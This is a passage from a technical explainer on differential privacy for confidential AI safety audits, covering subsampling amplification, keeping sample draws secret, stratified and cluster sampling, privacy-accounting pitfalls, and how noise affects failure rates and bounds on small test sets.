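An auditor who publishes many figures would probably use Gaussian noise, for which the proof above is not enough. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) analysed this case in *Subsampling is not Magic* to explain why several teams training models privately had got better models with large batches of records, even though small batches benefit more from amplification. In each step of such training, a program draws a random batch and computes a gradient for each record, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model to fit that record better. It clips the gradients to a maximum length, adds them up and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

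The analysis also covers an average loss, because it requires only that each record adds a quantity of limited size to a sum, that the program includes each record independently with probability q, and that the noise is Gaussian. A clipped loss meets the first requirement and can be treated as a gradient with one entry.

Let L be the sum of the losses in the sample and σ the standard deviation of the noise added to it. Dividing the noisy sum by q gives an estimate of the sum for the full set, with variance

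Var(L)/q² + (σ/q)².

The first term is the subsampling variance, which falls to zero as q approaches 1. The second is the effective noise variance. A smaller q allows a smaller σ, but dividing by q magnifies the noise, so whether this variance rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

Räisä and colleagues first consider an unlimited number of releases under a fixed total epsilon and delta. Each release then needs so much noise that a record that adds 1 to the sum with probability q looks almost the same as one that always adds q. Hiding a contribution of q with noise σ is as hard as hiding a contribution of 1 with noise σ/q, so every sampling rate needs the same effective noise, σ/q. They prove that this holds exactly in the limit. Subsampling still adds its own variance, so the full set is more accurate. In their calculations with a finite number of releases, smaller samples also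 had more effective noise, and the difference shrank faster at small epsilons as the number of releases grew.

For a single release, they prove that the effective noise σ/q falls as q rises, provided that a certain condition holds. If no record can add more than 1 to the sum, their condition simplifies to

σ > 1/√(2ε′), where ε′ = ln(1 + (exp(ε) − 1)/q).

With epsilon and delta fixed, the proof uses the shape of the normal curve's tail to show that the σ required grows less than proportionally with q. Räisä and colleagues could not prove that the condition always holds in practice, but they conjectured that it does whenever epsilon and q are both at least four times delta. With delta at 0.00001, they checked a wide grid of sampling rates and epsilons up to 4 and found no exception.

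Kalinin (2024) proved the conjecture in *Notes on Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*. Delta always falls as σ rises, so it is enough to show that delta at the borderline value σ = 1/√(2ε′) is larger than the conjecture permits. This reduces to an inequality about the tail of the normal distribution, which Kalinin proves with calculus. The factor of four can be lowered to about 3.83, but just below that the condition can fail.

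The theorem needs some such limit, because when q is at most delta, sampling alone satisfies the definition of differential privacy and the auditor can leave out the noise. A test set of 1,000 records is far too small to sample at such a low rate.

For 1,000 records with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, the exact formulas give noise with a standard deviation of 0.0042 for the full set and 0.0143 for a random tenth. The standard deviation is about 3.4 times as large for the subsample, almost the same ratio as with Laplace noise.

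An auditor who instead uses the simpler formula for Gaussian noise, the one with √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), may get the opposite answer. At epsilon = 0.01 and the same delta, that formula gives about 5% less noise for a tenth of the records than for all of them. This apparent gain arises only because the formula overstates the noise needed in both cases, and overstates it more for the full set.

These results hold for Poisson sampling under the add/remove convention. Räisä and colleagues left out fixed-size samples because other researchers had found problems with the existing privacy calculations for them. The hospital's auditor, who would draw exactly 30 records under the replacement convention, can rely on the Laplace proof.

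### When running every test costs too much

All of this assumes that the auditor can afford to test every record. Räisä and colleagues conclude that the benefit of subsampling is the computation it saves, and for AI agents the saving can be large. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 long research and engineering tasks, three times each. The average cost of an attempt ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. At the higher price, 1,000 such tasks would cost about $90,000, and a random sample of 100 would cost about $9,000.

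Other tests are cheap enough to run in full. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) puts the cost of running all of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, at about $225. Subsampling could save most of that, but the saving would hardly justify tripling the error.

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 confidential tasks but can pay to run only 100, which it draws at random. If it keeps the draw secret, it can use amplification. If it lets people find out which tasks it used, it must add enough noise to protect tasks known to be in the sample. The table compares these options with running the full set, again for a failure rate of 20%.

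| Option | Tasks run | Total error at ε = 1 | Total error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sample, with amplification | 100 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| Known sample, without amplification | 100 | 0.042 | 0.147 |
| Full set | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

The secret sample always gives a more accurate estimate than the known one. Both have the same sampling error, but the secret sample needs less noise because ε′ is larger than ε whenever q is below 1. At ε = 1 the difference is small because most of the error comes from sampling. Amplification cuts the noise by two thirds but the total error by only about 5%. At ε = 0.1, the noise for the known sample has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which makes the estimate close to useless. Keeping the sample secret reduces the total error to 4.5 points.

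Amplification is therefore most valuable to an auditor who wants strong privacy and can run only a few tests. But if the draw leaks, the tasks in the secret sample have a guarantee of only ε′, which is 2.9 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. If the auditor had planned for a known sample, those tasks would have kept the full guarantee, and the 900 tasks left out would have been perfectly protected.

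An auditor with little money could instead run all 1,000 tasks and limit how long the agent works on each. This is usually worse because it biases the result. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that agents solved around 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A limit below 10 million tokens would have understated the success rate by about eight percentage points, and adding more tasks would not have corrected the error. The sampling error from running 100 tasks is half as large and equally likely to raise or lower the estimate.

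Choosing the tasks carefully can also save money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes methods that shrink ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in model rankings. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only tasks of medium difficulty. The strategies in *Evaluating More with Less* use the tasks' text, categories and estimated difficulty to choose among them.

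But amplification does not apply to tasks chosen this way, because the choice depends on what the records contain. The privacy guarantee can even be weaker than without sampling, as with the draw that favoured patients over 80.

For estimating an agent's average failure rate, 300 attempts on 300 different tasks are better than three attempts on each of 100 tasks. More tasks reduce the sampling error, and they also reduce the sensitivity of the average, which reduces the noise. Repeated attempts at the same task are useful for measuring consistency, as Li, Yang and colleagues did, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

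### When the test set is already a sample

Amplification improves accuracy without discarding data in one situation, when the test set is already a secret random sample from a larger group. If the hospital secretly picked its 300 patients at random from a list of 3,000, the auditor can guarantee epsilon = 1 to everyone on the list while adding only the noise for ε′ = 2.9, which has a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.47. This does not contradict the proof, because the proof compares a sample with the full set, and here the auditor never had the other 2,700 records.

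At a failure rate of 12%, this hardly changes the total error, which stays at about 1.9 points because most of it is sampling error. With epsilon = 0.1, the total error falls from 5.1 points to 2.0.

*Usable Differential Privacy* (2018), a study of the research data-sharing tool PSI, reports that people who upload a dataset can enter the size of the population it was sampled from. PSI then reduces the noise accordingly. The study warns against using this option if the data are not a truly random sample, if the population is smaller than stated, or if someone's presence in the sample could become known.

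Overestimating the population's size can seriously weaken the privacy guarantee. If the auditor believes the hospital drew its patients from 30,000 people, it will set ε′ at 5.15 to reach epsilon = 1. If the hospital drew them from only 3,000, the real epsilon is 2.9.

Amplification also requires a real list of people from which someone drew the test set at random, and the privacy guarantee must cover everyone on that list. Statisticians often treat a test set as a sample from an unlimited population of future patients, which is enough for calculating sampling error but not for amplification. Drechsler and Bailie (2024), in *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data*, point out that amplification disappears if the guarantee treats the list as fixed and compares only different samples from it.

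Real samples are rarely simple random draws. *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* (2020) notes that earlier work on amplification assumed a draw that does not depend on the data, which is often untrue of surveys. Drechsler and Bailie summarise what is known about the common designs:

| How the hospital picks patients | Amplification |
|---|---|
| It draws whole wards at random and includes every patient in them | Negligible, unless the wards and epsilon are very small |
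| It draws the same share at random from every age group | For small epsilon, roughly proportional to that share, after minor adjustments to the method |
| It draws more from age groups whose results vary more | Probably negative, so privacy gets worse |
| It gives some patients a higher chance of selection | For small epsilon, set by the highest chance that any patient had |
| It takes every tenth name on the list | None, unless the list is in truly random order |

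The ward design fails because all the patients in a ward enter the test set together. Even if only a tenth of the hospital's patients are in the sample, anyone who learns that a ward was included knows that all of its patients were.

Amplification counts only if the names of the people in the test set stay secret from everyone the guarantee is meant to protect them against. The amplified guarantee therefore doesn't hold against the hospital staff who made the selection, or against anyone a patient tells about taking part. Drechsler and Bailie add that the sampling plan can also be confidential. If the hospital looked at the list of patients before deciding how many to take from each ward, the plan reveals something about them. Strictly, the hospital would have to add noise to the plan before publishing it. Drechsler and Bailie suspect that a simple description would do little harm, but nobody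 has yet worked out how to measure the risk.

Many AI test sets are not random samples. For example, experts may write hazardous prompts by hand or pick the most instructive cases from an archive. The auditor then has to add the full noise for the records it holds.

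## Can the sample be kept secret?

An auditor can keep the sample secret from the public, but usually not from a developer that runs the model on its own servers. This matters because amplification works only against people who cannot tell which records the auditor drew.

### What each observer can learn

In the hospital case, suppose the auditor tests the model on 30 of the 300 patients and adds the noise needed for ε′ = 2.9. Amplification reduces this to ε = 1.

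| Observer | Guarantee for a patient in the sample | Guarantee for a patient left out |
|---|---|---|
| The public, which sees only the noisy rate | 1 | 1 |
| A clerk who knows the draw but not the results | 2.9 | The rate reveals nothing |
| A developer that serves the model through its API | 2.9 for the answer key, none for the case | The rate reveals nothing |
| Auditor's staff who see the exact losses | None | None for records they can open |
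| A developer whose model runs in an enclave that hides the draw | 1 | 1 |

The developer reads the 30 cases as they arrive, so it knows which cases were drawn. The noise still protects the physicians' answer keys, but less strongly. The developer's chance of correctly guessing something about a key can rise from 50% to 95%, compared with 73% at epsilon = 1.

The auditor could hide which cases it sampled by sending the developer all 300 and averaging the losses on a secret 30. But it would then have to run all 300 cases, and averaging all 300 losses would give a more accurate rate at the same epsilon. Hiding the sample this way makes sense only if grading is the main cost, for example if physicians grade each answer by hand. The developer would then see every case but not know which 30 the physicians graded, and the amplified guarantee would cover the physicians' grades.

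The draw can also leak through software. Programs usually make random draws from a starting number called a seed, and researchers often publish the seed so that others can reproduce their work. Anyone who has the seed, the code and the order of the records can repeat the draw.

A partial leak weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. If someone learns that all 30 sampled patients came from a certain group of 60, then given that knowledge, each of the 60 had a 50% chance of selection. The amplification theorem then gives those 60 patients an epsilon of 2.26 instead of 1.

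An enclave can keep both the cases and the draw from the developer, but encrypting the records is not enough. The computer's owner may be able to see which memory locations a program reads, and could then tell which 30 of 300 records it fetched. Sasy and Ohrimenko therefore designed sampling methods for enclaves that also hide the positions of the sampled records (*Oblivious Sampling Algorithms for Private Data Analysis*, 2020). If people grade the answers outside the enclave, as in the AVERI test, they still learn the draw.

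### When the sample's size depends on the records

A secret sample can still make privacy worse if the auditor uses the records to decide how many to test. *Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling (Working Paper)* (Bun, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) shows that epsilon can grow by a factor equal to the sensitivity of the sample size, which is the most that adding or removing one record can change that size.

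Suppose an auditor has a set of hazardous prompts and tests 30 cyberattack prompts if the set contains at least 100 of them, and 10 otherwise. If the set contains exactly 100, removing one cyberattack prompt cuts the sample from 30 to 10. If the model fails on every prompt tested, the number of failures falls by 20. If the auditor publishes that number with only enough noise to hide a change of one failure, the real epsilon is 20 times what the auditor intended.

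Bun and colleagues also state that epsilon never grows by more than this factor. That cannot be right in general, because a fixed sample size has a sensitivity of 0, and an epsilon of 0 would mean the result reveals nothing. Their warning doesn't depend on this claim. The later version, *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes*, shows the danger with a noisy count of the sampled records.

### Sampling by hazard category

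Auditors often want every hazard category in the sample, so they draw from each category separately, which is called stratified sampling. If they test the same share of each category, the number of items to draw is rarely whole, and ordinary rounding creates a privacy problem.

Suppose a test set has ten categories of 30 prompts, and the auditor wants to test about 15 prompts in proportion to category size. Each category's share is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, for a total of 20 tests. Now add one prompt to the first category. The other nine shares fall to 15 × 30/301, or 1.495, which rounds down to 1. The extra prompt cuts the sample from 20 to 11. With this kind of rounding, the sensitivity can be as large as the number of categories.

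Under the replacement convention, the total stays at 300, so changing one prompt can alter the sample sizes of at most two categories, by one each. Even then, amplification can disappear. If a tenth of each category is tested, rounded to the nearest whole number, a category of 14 always supplies one prompt and a category of 15 always supplies two. Moving a prompt between categories can therefore be certain to change the sample, rather than having a 10% chance of changing it.

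The simplest solution is to treat the category sizes as public. The auditor can then draw a fixed number of items from each category, and the amplification theorem applies to each category at its own sampling rate. This is reasonable for hazard categories, which benchmark developers tend to publish, but a poor choice for patients grouped by diagnosis, because the diagnosis is sensitive.

If the categories must stay secret, Poisson sampling works as long as the auditor sets the rates without looking at the records. With ε′ = 1, sampling biological-weapons prompts at 50% and all others at 10% gives the first group an epsilon of 0.62 and the second 0.16. The epsilon for hiding which group a prompt belongs to is the sum of the two, 0.78.

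Uneven rates also require more noise. To estimate the failure rate for the whole test set, the auditor must weight each result by one over its chance of selection. If 30 of 300 prompts concern biological weapons, the auditor tests about 42 prompts in all, but each tested prompt on another subject has a weight of 10 and can change the estimate by 10/300. This is the same sensitivity as an ordinary average over only 30 prompts. Drechsler and Bailie point out that the sensitivity is even larger if changing one record also changes the weights of others.

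Poisson sampling makes the number of tests unpredictable, which is awkward for an auditor on a budget. In 2020 Bun and colleagues conjectured that random rounding would solve this, and a later version of their paper proves it. Sampling 10% of a category of 14 prompts gives 1.4, so the auditor tests one prompt with probability 60% and two with probability 40%. Adding a fifteenth prompt changes these odds only slightly, raising the probability of testing two from 40% to 50%.

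For a sampling rate r, with at least 1/r records in every category, the theorem gives

ε = ln(1 + 2r(exp(2ε′) − 1)) + ln(1 + r(exp(2ε′) − 1)).

This bound is about 6rε′ when ε′ is small. For r = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.1, it is 0.065, compared with 0.0105 for a simple random draw. At ε′ = 1 it is 1.32, which is worse than ε′ itself. To get a bound below ε′ in that case, the auditor would have to test less than about 7% of each category. A more careful proof might reduce the factor of six.

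Another option is to test more prompts in categories where results vary more. This method, called Neyman allocation, makes an average more accurate when there is no privacy noise, but it can increase privacy loss. *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* tried it on simulated data about US businesses, with a sample of 10,000 split among 12 size classes. Changing the data on one business raised one class's allocation from 225 to 244 and lowered most of the others. These increases and decreases total 37, so some published statistics would have 37 times the intended epsilon. An auditor runs the same risk by using a pilot test on confidential prompts to decide how many prompts to test in each category. A pilot on an unrelated public benchmark avoids this risk.

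### Families of similar prompts

Many test sets contain families of prompts, such as several wordings of one dangerous request. An auditor who wants to know whether the wording matters might draw families at random and test every prompt in them. This is cluster sampling, which adds very little privacy for the same reason that drawing whole hospital wards adds little.

Suppose the model fails on every prompt in one family and on no others. The failure count is then high if the family is in the sample and zero if it isn't, so even a noisy count can reveal whether the family was sampled.

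*Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* proves how much amplification remains. If every family has c prompts and the auditor draws a share q of the families, the best guarantee that holds for every private procedure is, under the add/remove convention,

ε = ln(1 + q(exp(ε′) − 1) / (q + (1 − q)exp(−2cε′))).

The table applies this to an auditor who draws a tenth of the families.

| Prompts per family | ε when ε′ = 1 | ε when ε′ = 0.1 |
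|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.086 |

At ε′ = 1, families of two already remove most of the benefit. Making the families similar helps less than one might expect. Bun and colleagues found that amplification was still negligible with two large families in which every record is an independent coin toss, because chance alone makes the two totals differ by more than the noise can hide.

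Sampling prompts individually protects a family better than sampling the family as a unit. Suppose a family consists of five wordings of one request, the sampling rate is 10%, and ε′ = 1 for each prompt. The request has an epsilon of 2.76 if the auditor includes or excludes all five together, but 0.79 (five times 0.159) if it decides on each prompt separately. The second figure is lower because the sample will rarely contain more than one or two of the five.

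*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) derives tighter guarantees for groups by analysing the draw and the noise together. For Laplace noise with a delta of 0, the 0.79 figure is already exact, so the method helps mainly with Gaussian noise or a positive delta.

An auditor that needs whole families can instead treat each family as one record. It draws families at random, averages the losses within each one and publishes the average over families. The amplification theorem then applies in full, but the noise has to be scaled to the number of families. If the auditor draws six families of five, it gets 30 results but has to add as much noise as it would for a test set of six.

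### What the sample's size reveals

If the auditor decides in advance to draw 30 of 300 patient records, publishing that number reveals nothing about the records. Under Poisson sampling the sample size is random, and publishing it lets readers work out how likely each patient was to be in the sample. If the auditor samples at 10% and happens to get 45 patients, readers who know the size can put each patient's chance at 15%. With noise set for ε′ = 2.9, this raises epsilon from 1 to 1.27.

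Keeping the sample secret is harder when the number of records is also secret, as it may be when a phone maker evaluates a model on its customers' phones. If each phone decides at random whether to report, the server can count the reports, but the usual amplification guarantees assume that nobody learns the size of the sample. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) studies this problem for private training, where a server collects many random batches of data.

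Publishing a noisy count separately doesn't solve the problem, because the count and the result depend on the same secret draw and can together reveal information that neither reveals alone.

Feldman and colleagues instead add a random number of dummy records, which contribute zero to the sum. They draw this number from a public distribution that does not depend on the data. The server sees only the total number of records, real and dummy. If a real record disappears, the same total can still occur with one more dummy in its place, so the sum changes by only one record's contribution. The privacy analysis treats the total and the noisy sum as a single release and applies amplification to both.

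Dummies also help when the server can process only a limited number of records at a time. Without them, adding a record to a full batch pushes out another person's record, so the sum can change by two contributions.

In tests on training runs, adding dummy records raised epsilon by less than 1% once their average number reached the standard deviation of the batch size. If 10% of 300 records were sampled, that average would be about five. But a training run spreads its privacy loss over many batches, so this figure does not apply to a single audit. Hiding a single count at epsilon = 1 and a delta of one in a million would take about 14 dummies on average. A developer that reads every prompt would also be able to spot blank dummies.

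### Errors in privacy accounting

Auditors who publish several results often rely on software called a privacy accountant to calculate the total epsilon. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways these calculations go wrong.

One mistake is to draw samples of a fixed size but use an accountant that assumes Poisson sampling. Their example has 10,000 releases, each computed from a random 0.1% of the records, with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 0.8 times the largest contribution of any record. At a delta of one in a million, the total epsilon is 0.96 for Poisson sampling and 15.26 for fixed-size sampling. With fixed-size sampling, an adversary's odds could therefore grow by a factor of about four million, instead of the 2.6 calculated for Poisson sampling.

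The gap arises because a record that enters a fixed-size sample replaces another. If contributions range from −1 to 1, the sum can change by 2 instead of 1, so the auditor needs twice the noise. This does not affect a count of failures, because swapping a 0 for a 1 changes the count by only 1. It does matter when the auditor publishes the average difference between two models' losses on the same records, since that difference can be negative or positive.

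The two neighbouring datasets that are easiest to tell apart after one release may not be the easiest after several. Lebeda and colleagues give a counterexample with two releases, each of which applies a form of randomised response to a random half of the records. For one release, it is enough to check the effect of removing a record. For two releases at epsilon = 0.29, that check gives a delta of 0.167, but adding a record gives 0.229. Google's privacy library calculates both and takes the larger.

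Under the replacement convention, even that may not be enough. One patient's case might raise the first published figure and lower the second, while its replacement does the opposite. Lebeda and colleagues show that this combination can be the worst case for Laplace noise. They also correct a 2020 paper's claim that Poisson and fixed-size sampling give identical guarantees under replacement.

Calculating the sampling rate can also use confidential information. Under add/remove, the number of records is secret, so an auditor who divides 30 by the exact number has used a secret to calculate epsilon. The auditor can use a private estimate of the number instead. The safe choice is a low estimate, because a high one would make the sampling rate look too small and the guarantee too strong. Lebeda and colleagues, however, suggest that the estimate should err on the high side.

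Reusing a sample causes a further error. Drechsler and Bailie warn that the usual rules for adding up privacy losses do not apply when the draws depend on each other. If two failure rates come from separate random draws of 30 patients, and each has an epsilon of 1 after amplification, the total epsilon is at most 2. If both come from the same secret 30, the noise alone gives a total epsilon of 5.8, which amplification reduces only to 3.5.

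### What the auditor has to document

Before claiming an amplified epsilon, the auditor should be able to document the following:

1. **Secrecy:** who made the draw, who has seen it or the logs, and how the auditor protected the seed.
2. **Scope:** which observers the amplified epsilon covers, and the value of ε′ that applies to everyone else.
3. **Design:** the exact sampling method, the rate for each category, and evidence that the auditor chose them without using the confidential records.
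4. **Unit of privacy:** whether the guarantee covers a record, a patient or a family of prompts, and what counts as a neighbouring dataset.
5. **Sizes:** which sample and category sizes are public, and how the auditor hid any that are not.
6. **Calculation:** the formula or software, the sampling method it assumes, and every other result that used the same sample.

Lebeda and colleagues recommend disclosing any mismatch between the actual sampling method and the one assumed in the privacy calculation. If the auditor cannot keep secret which records were sampled, it has to add the full noise required for a known sample, and the sampling still must not depend on the records.

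## How much noise can a small test set bear?

Adding the full noise for epsilon = 1 barely changes a failure rate computed on 300 records. Many safety test sets are about that size, and some are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviews three sets of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT (313 items), HarmBench (400) and AdvBench (520), as well as XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts test whether a model refuses too much. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 279 questions from VCT-V2, a virology test, and 100 text-only questions from HPCT, a test on human pathogens.

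Tests of AI agents are often smaller still. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and a LangChain tool-use test with 20 questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. These three measure capability rather than safety, but a safety test for agents faces the same costs. Expert labels are expensive too. The same paper cites a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost about $2 million to annotate.

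| Test set | Records | Noise at ε = 1 (percentage points) | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain tool use | 20 | 7.1 | 71 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 1.9 | 19 |
| HPCT, text only | 100 | 1.4 | 14 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 250 | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| VCT-V2 | 279 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.27 | 2.7 |

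The noise figures are standard deviations of the Laplace noise added to a failure rate. Several of these test sets are public and don't need this protection, so they serve only as a guide to size. A 0/1 loss is the usual case. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Losses without an upper limit need to be clipped before noise is added.

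Test sets may shrink further, since *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that several safety benchmarks can be cut by 97–99%. This would let small laboratories and outside auditors test more models, but it is a poor choice for a private failure rate because the noise grows as the test set shrinks. Cutting 520 prompts by 97% leaves 16 and raises the noise at epsilon = 1 from 0.27 to 8.8 percentage points, however well the 16 are chosen.

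### Noise against sampling error

Privacy noise has a standard deviation of √2/(nε), so it shrinks as 1/n. Sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure rate, so it shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Records | Noise, ε = 1 | Noise, ε = 0.1 | Sampling error, p = 20% | Sampling error, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 28 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
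| 300 | 0.47 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.31 |

With 300 records, epsilon = 1 and a failure rate of 20%, the privacy noise raises the total error only 2% above the sampling error. At epsilon = 0.1, the noise is twice as large as the sampling error. With only 50 records at epsilon = 0.1, the noise makes the published rate useless.

Because noise shrinks faster, it is tempting to say that privacy costs nothing in the long run. Karwa and Vadhan (2017), in *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, warn that this reasoning hides the other quantities in the formula, which can push the "long run" out to very large n. For a failure rate, the two errors are equal when

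n = 2 / (ε² p(1 − p)).

At a 20% failure rate, the privacy noise is as large as the sampling error when the test set has 13 records for epsilon = 1, or 1,250 for epsilon = 0.1. At a 1% failure rate, those sizes rise to about 200 and 20,000. The noise matters more at low failure rates because the sampling error shrinks with the failure rate while the noise stays the same.

### One catastrophic failure

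If the model recommends a fatal dose on one of the 300 hospital cases, that may be the most important finding of the audit. But the privacy guarantee is meant to hide what happened on any one record, so it would hide this finding too.

Even without noise, an overall failure rate doesn't show whether any of 36 failures was fatal. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed grade failures by severity. To report severity, the auditor publishes a separate count of catastrophic failures, which uses up some of the privacy budget. At epsilon = 1, the count gets Laplace noise of scale 1. The published count is then above 0.5 with probability 30% if the true count is 0 and 70% if it is 1. A reader who picks whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer to the published count is right 70% of the time, but only 52% of the time at epsilon = 0.1.

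A regulator would want fewer false alarms than that. If it investigates only when the published count exceeds 2.3, it will investigate 5% of audits with no catastrophic failure and 13.6% of audits with exactly one. No other noise distribution with the same epsilon and delta = 0 could raise the 13.6% without also raising the 5%, because one record can make an alarm at most 2.72 times as likely, and 2.72 × 5% is 13.6%.

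Several failures are easier to detect than one. With the same threshold, the regulator would detect four catastrophic failures with probability 91%. At epsilon = 0.1, there would have to be forty failures to give the same probability of detection.

The loss is serious because a single failure can settle whether a model is capable of a harmful behaviour, which a failure rate cannot do. Kaur separates this question from how often the behaviour occurs. If an auditor's procedure wrongly reports a harmful output 1% of the time, one reproduced failure multiplies by 100 the odds that the model is capable of it. A clean result hardly changes those odds when the behaviour is rare. At epsilon = 1, the noisy count can multiply the odds that a particular record failed by at most 2.72.

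With or without noise added for privacy, an auditor with a few hundred records will usually miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a set of 313 prompts will show no failure 73% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

### What a clean result still proves

Noise does much less to weaken the opposite claim, that the failure rate is below some bound. Without noise, an auditor who sees no failures in n records can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 records.

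With noise, suppose the published count is exactly 0. If the true count were k, the noise would have to be −k or lower for the published count to be 0 or less, which has probability exp(−kε)/2. Averaging over the possible values of k at failure rate p gives

½ (1 − p(1 − exp(−ε)))ⁿ.

The upper bound is the p at which this equals 5%, namely

(1 − 0.1^(1/n)) / (1 − exp(−ε)).

For 300 records and epsilon = 1, the bound is 1.2%. Awan and Slavković (2019), in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data*, derive the most accurate one-sided bounds that differential privacy allows for 0/1 data. Their noise is a random whole number plus a uniform random fraction between −½ and ½, and it gives the same bound as Laplace noise whenever the published count is a whole number. The table compares the bounds, and its private columns give the median over repeated audits because the noise is as likely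 to be positive as negative.

| Records | True failures | Bound without noise | Median bound, ε = 1 | Median bound, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 47% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 49% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.36% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% | 0.51% | 2.5% |

At epsilon = 1, the noise barely changes the median bound. Even without noise, zero failures in 300 records gives an upper bound equivalent to three failures on average, so noise of about one failure adds little. At epsilon = 0.1, the bounds for zero failures and one failure are almost the same, and both are eight times the noise-free bound for zero failures.

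The noise makes the bound vary from audit to audit. With 300 records, no failures and epsilon = 1, a published count of 2 would raise the bound to 2.2%. In about one clean audit in twenty, the published count is below −2.3, and the method then rejects every failure rate, including zero. The auditor can avoid this by deciding beforehand never to report a bound lower than the one for a published count of 0. This only widens some intervals, so the 95% confidence still holds.

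### Reporting the failure anyway

The auditor could raise epsilon enough to distinguish zero failures from one. Being right 95% of the time in either case requires an epsilon of at least ln 19, or about 2.9, with any private method, and 4.6 with Laplace noise. But any result that reliable would also let someone who knows the results for the other 299 patients learn the last patient's result with the same reliability.

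A large epsilon may be acceptable for hazardous prompts, because a reader can't learn anything about a prompt's wording from a count of failures without already having candidate prompts to try on the model. For patient data, a large epsilon is harder to defend, because the model's failure can itself be a clue to the diagnosis.

Patients can also consent before the test to let the auditor publish the model's exact results on their records, so the noise only has to protect the other patients. This works because each loss depends on one record. Asking patients only after the model has failed on their cases is risky, because if their answers depend on what their records contain, the lack of an exact result can reveal something about those who refused. Patients who volunteer may also differ from the rest, so the model's failure rate on their records may not represent its failure rate across the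 whole hospital.

The auditor can also keep the published figure noisy and give the failing record to the developer or a regulator in confidence. Differential privacy still limits what the public learns from the figure, but it offers no protection against whoever receives the record. Sharing a patient's case requires a legal basis, and sharing a secret prompt usually means retiring it, because the developer can train on it. Kaur warns that a model can learn to refuse a particular wording without becoming safer in general, so a fix for the one disclosed prompt is weak evidence that the model is safer.

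The recipient's next actions can also leak information. If the regulator blocks the model because of one case, the block is a public result that depends on one record and has no added noise. An auditor that wants the power to stop a release over a single failure should say openly that the privacy guarantee does not cover this decision.

Burnat and Davidson give another reason not to rely only on a noisy statistic for rare failures. In their model, the regulator has limited capacity to follow up on the published statistics, and the developer knows how the regulator will divide that capacity. In one example with three equal harms, the regulator gives 60% of its follow-up and 80% of its epsilon to the first. The developer then leaves 95% of each of the other two harms unfixed, compared with 84% when the regulator treats all three alike. These figures are calculated for a hypothetical, rational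 developer. But if the count of catastrophic failures is too noisy to trigger an investigation, a developer has less reason to work on those failures.

### Error bars that hold for small test sets

The usual advice for AI evaluations is to report a standard error with every score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score as the 95% interval. Bowyer and colleagues object that this fails for test sets below a few hundred items. In their simulations with known success rates, nominal 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes every item, this method gives an interval of zero width, even though the true rate is still uncertain. They recommend Wilson intervals, an older method for proportions, or Bayesian ones.

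The earlier formula for the hospital's noisy rate has the same weakness. Its privacy term keeps the interval from having zero width when the published rate is 0, but the interval is still too short. For a published rate of 0 with 300 records and epsilon = 1, the formula gives an upper end of 0.9%. Awan and Slavković's one-sided method gives 1.6% at the matching confidence level of 97.5%.

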